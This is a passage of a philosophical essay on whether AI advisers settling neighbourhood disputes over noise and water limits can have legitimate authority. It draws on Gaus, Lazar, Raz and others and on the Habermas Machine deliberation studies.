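Ben would rather have no rule than stop at nine, and Nora would rather have no rule than let him play until one. Only the limits of ten and eleven are better than no rule for both of them, so these two make up what Gaus calls the eligible set. Nora prefers ten and Ben prefers eleven. Choosing between them is what Gaus calls an impure coordination game, in which everyone wants to agree on something but people disagree about what, as with the day for the drive.

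Gaus thinks that social life can lead people to converge on one eligible rule, because a rule becomes more useful as more people follow it. They can then hold one another to that rule, even though it was no better than the alternatives from an impartial point of view. An AI adviser might start this convergence by announcing eleven o'clock, as long as the neighbours followed it.

He also denies that people can get out of problems like the well through instrumental reasoning, in which they look for the best means to their ends, because each would still be tempted to cheat. He argues instead that a society of rule-followers can develop among people who began by pursuing only their own goals, without any of them reasoning their way into following rules. If so, most of an adviser's users may already be disposed to keep to a fair limit, and the adviser would not have to create that motive.

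Some people might prefer having no rule to having any rule that the others could accept. In Cato Unbound's *Moral Equilibria* (2011), Gaus discusses an imaginary extreme case, the Complete Alien, who has no sufficient reason to endorse any of our moral practices. Gaus thinks we have no moral authority over him but may still protect ourselves from him. The Alien also cannot veto the rules that the rest of us live by. An adviser could therefore lack authority over one household and still have it over the others on the street.

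Gaus and Hershovitz disagree about procedure. Gaus says that people can converge on an eligible rule without anyone having to justify how it was selected. This claim seems reasonable if a custom grows gradually from many people's choices, because nobody has imposed it on anyone else. The claim is less convincing if a company's software always proposes eleven. Both neighbours still do better than they would with no rule, but the company has settled the only question they disagreed about.

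### From two neighbours to a whole town

If everyone in a town follows the same adviser on noise, parking and water, its directives start to work like local laws. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) says that to govern is to settle on, implement and enforce the norms by which an institution functions. He thinks governing power needs to serve justified ends, follow proper procedures and belong to people with a right to exercise it. Proper procedures include limits on the power, rules that people know in advance and ways to challenge decisions. He assumes the right to govern comes from democratic authorisation, and using power wisely is not enough to confer it. Estlund likewise thought that expertise is not enough to confer the right to govern.

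Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, counts ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear examples of systems that exercise power over their users. He also explains that small effects can add up, since someone who could shift each voter's inclination by a fraction of a per cent might decide an evenly divided election. Likewise, Nora loses only two points if the adviser chooses eleven o'clock instead of ten, but an adviser that makes the same choice in ten thousand disputes lets its maker decide when a whole town goes to bed.

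Lazar adds a publicity requirement, which he illustrates with a town that appoints a hundred litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. One of them orders you to pick up some litter that you didn't drop. Lazar argues that the town has failed to give her authority over you, because you cannot find out whether she is a constable. His requirement resembles Raz's knowability condition, but Lazar thinks the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community as a whole. Any reasonably competent citizen should be able to work out whether the people who govern have the right to do so and are following proper procedures. If only Nora and Ben could see why the adviser chose eleven, that might satisfy Raz, but it would not satisfy Lazar once the whole town was using the adviser.

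Two neighbours who both agree to use an adviser may not need anything so elaborate. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, think that consent may justify some automated decisions and democratic authorisation may justify others, depending on the kind of power involved. They warn against treating public acceptance as proof of legitimacy, partly because people stop questioning systems they use every day. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that power is rightful, and points out that even a perfectly benevolent AI could lack it. The two uses are compatible, because people in a town might accept or reject an adviser regardless of whether it served their reasons.

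### What agreement on a statement shows

An AI could also help people write their own rule. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system they called the Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free and equal discussion can justify norms. The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in small groups. Each member wrote an opinion on a political question. One language model drafted several statements for the group, and another predicted how each member would rank them. A simulated election then chose the statement to present. Members criticised it, and the system revised it.

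Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. Tessler and colleagues repeated the exercise with a virtual citizens' assembly of about 200 people, chosen to resemble the British population, and got similar results. They also found that the revised statements gave dissenters' criticisms more weight than their numbers alone would have.

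In an earlier paper, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker and colleagues secretly left some members' opinions out of the drafting. Those members were more likely to disagree with the result, so people were not simply approving any well-written paragraph. In a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler and colleagues considered whether such systems could ease the conflict between wide participation, political equality and careful discussion.

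A group's agreement on a statement is some evidence that the statement serves its members' reasons, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Nora and Ben might both endorse "neighbours should stop playing music at a reasonable hour", but Ben thinks one in the morning is reasonable, so they have not agreed on a rule. A member may also agree by mistake. If Nora accepts eleven o'clock because she wrongly believes that her baby sleeps through the trumpet, she is like the man who accepts a glass of petrol because he thinks it is gin. And if discussion has moved her towards Ben's view, we need to know whether she changed her mind because of a consideration that matters to her or only because the prose was fluent.

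The winning statement may also lack authority over some members. Suppose the street votes on quiet hours, and four households have Ben's scores and one has Nora's. The majority will choose one in the morning, which is worse for Nora than no rule. On Gaus's test, that rule has no authority over her, however large the majority. The Habermas Machine's revisions might have helped her, but asking people which statement they prefer doesn't show whether they would rather have no rule.

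A better test would be a secret ballot on the exact rule, held after everyone had learned the relevant facts, with "no rule" as an option. The neighbours could vote again after living with the rule for three months. If every household preferred the rule both times, that would be good evidence that it served them all better than no rule.

Even a unanimous vote would not ensure that people had reason to obey. Nora and Ben could both sincerely vote for the 200-litre limit, because each would score 3 if both kept to it and 1 if neither did. But without a fine, a long future together or a sense of fairness, each would still have more reason to take extra the next morning.
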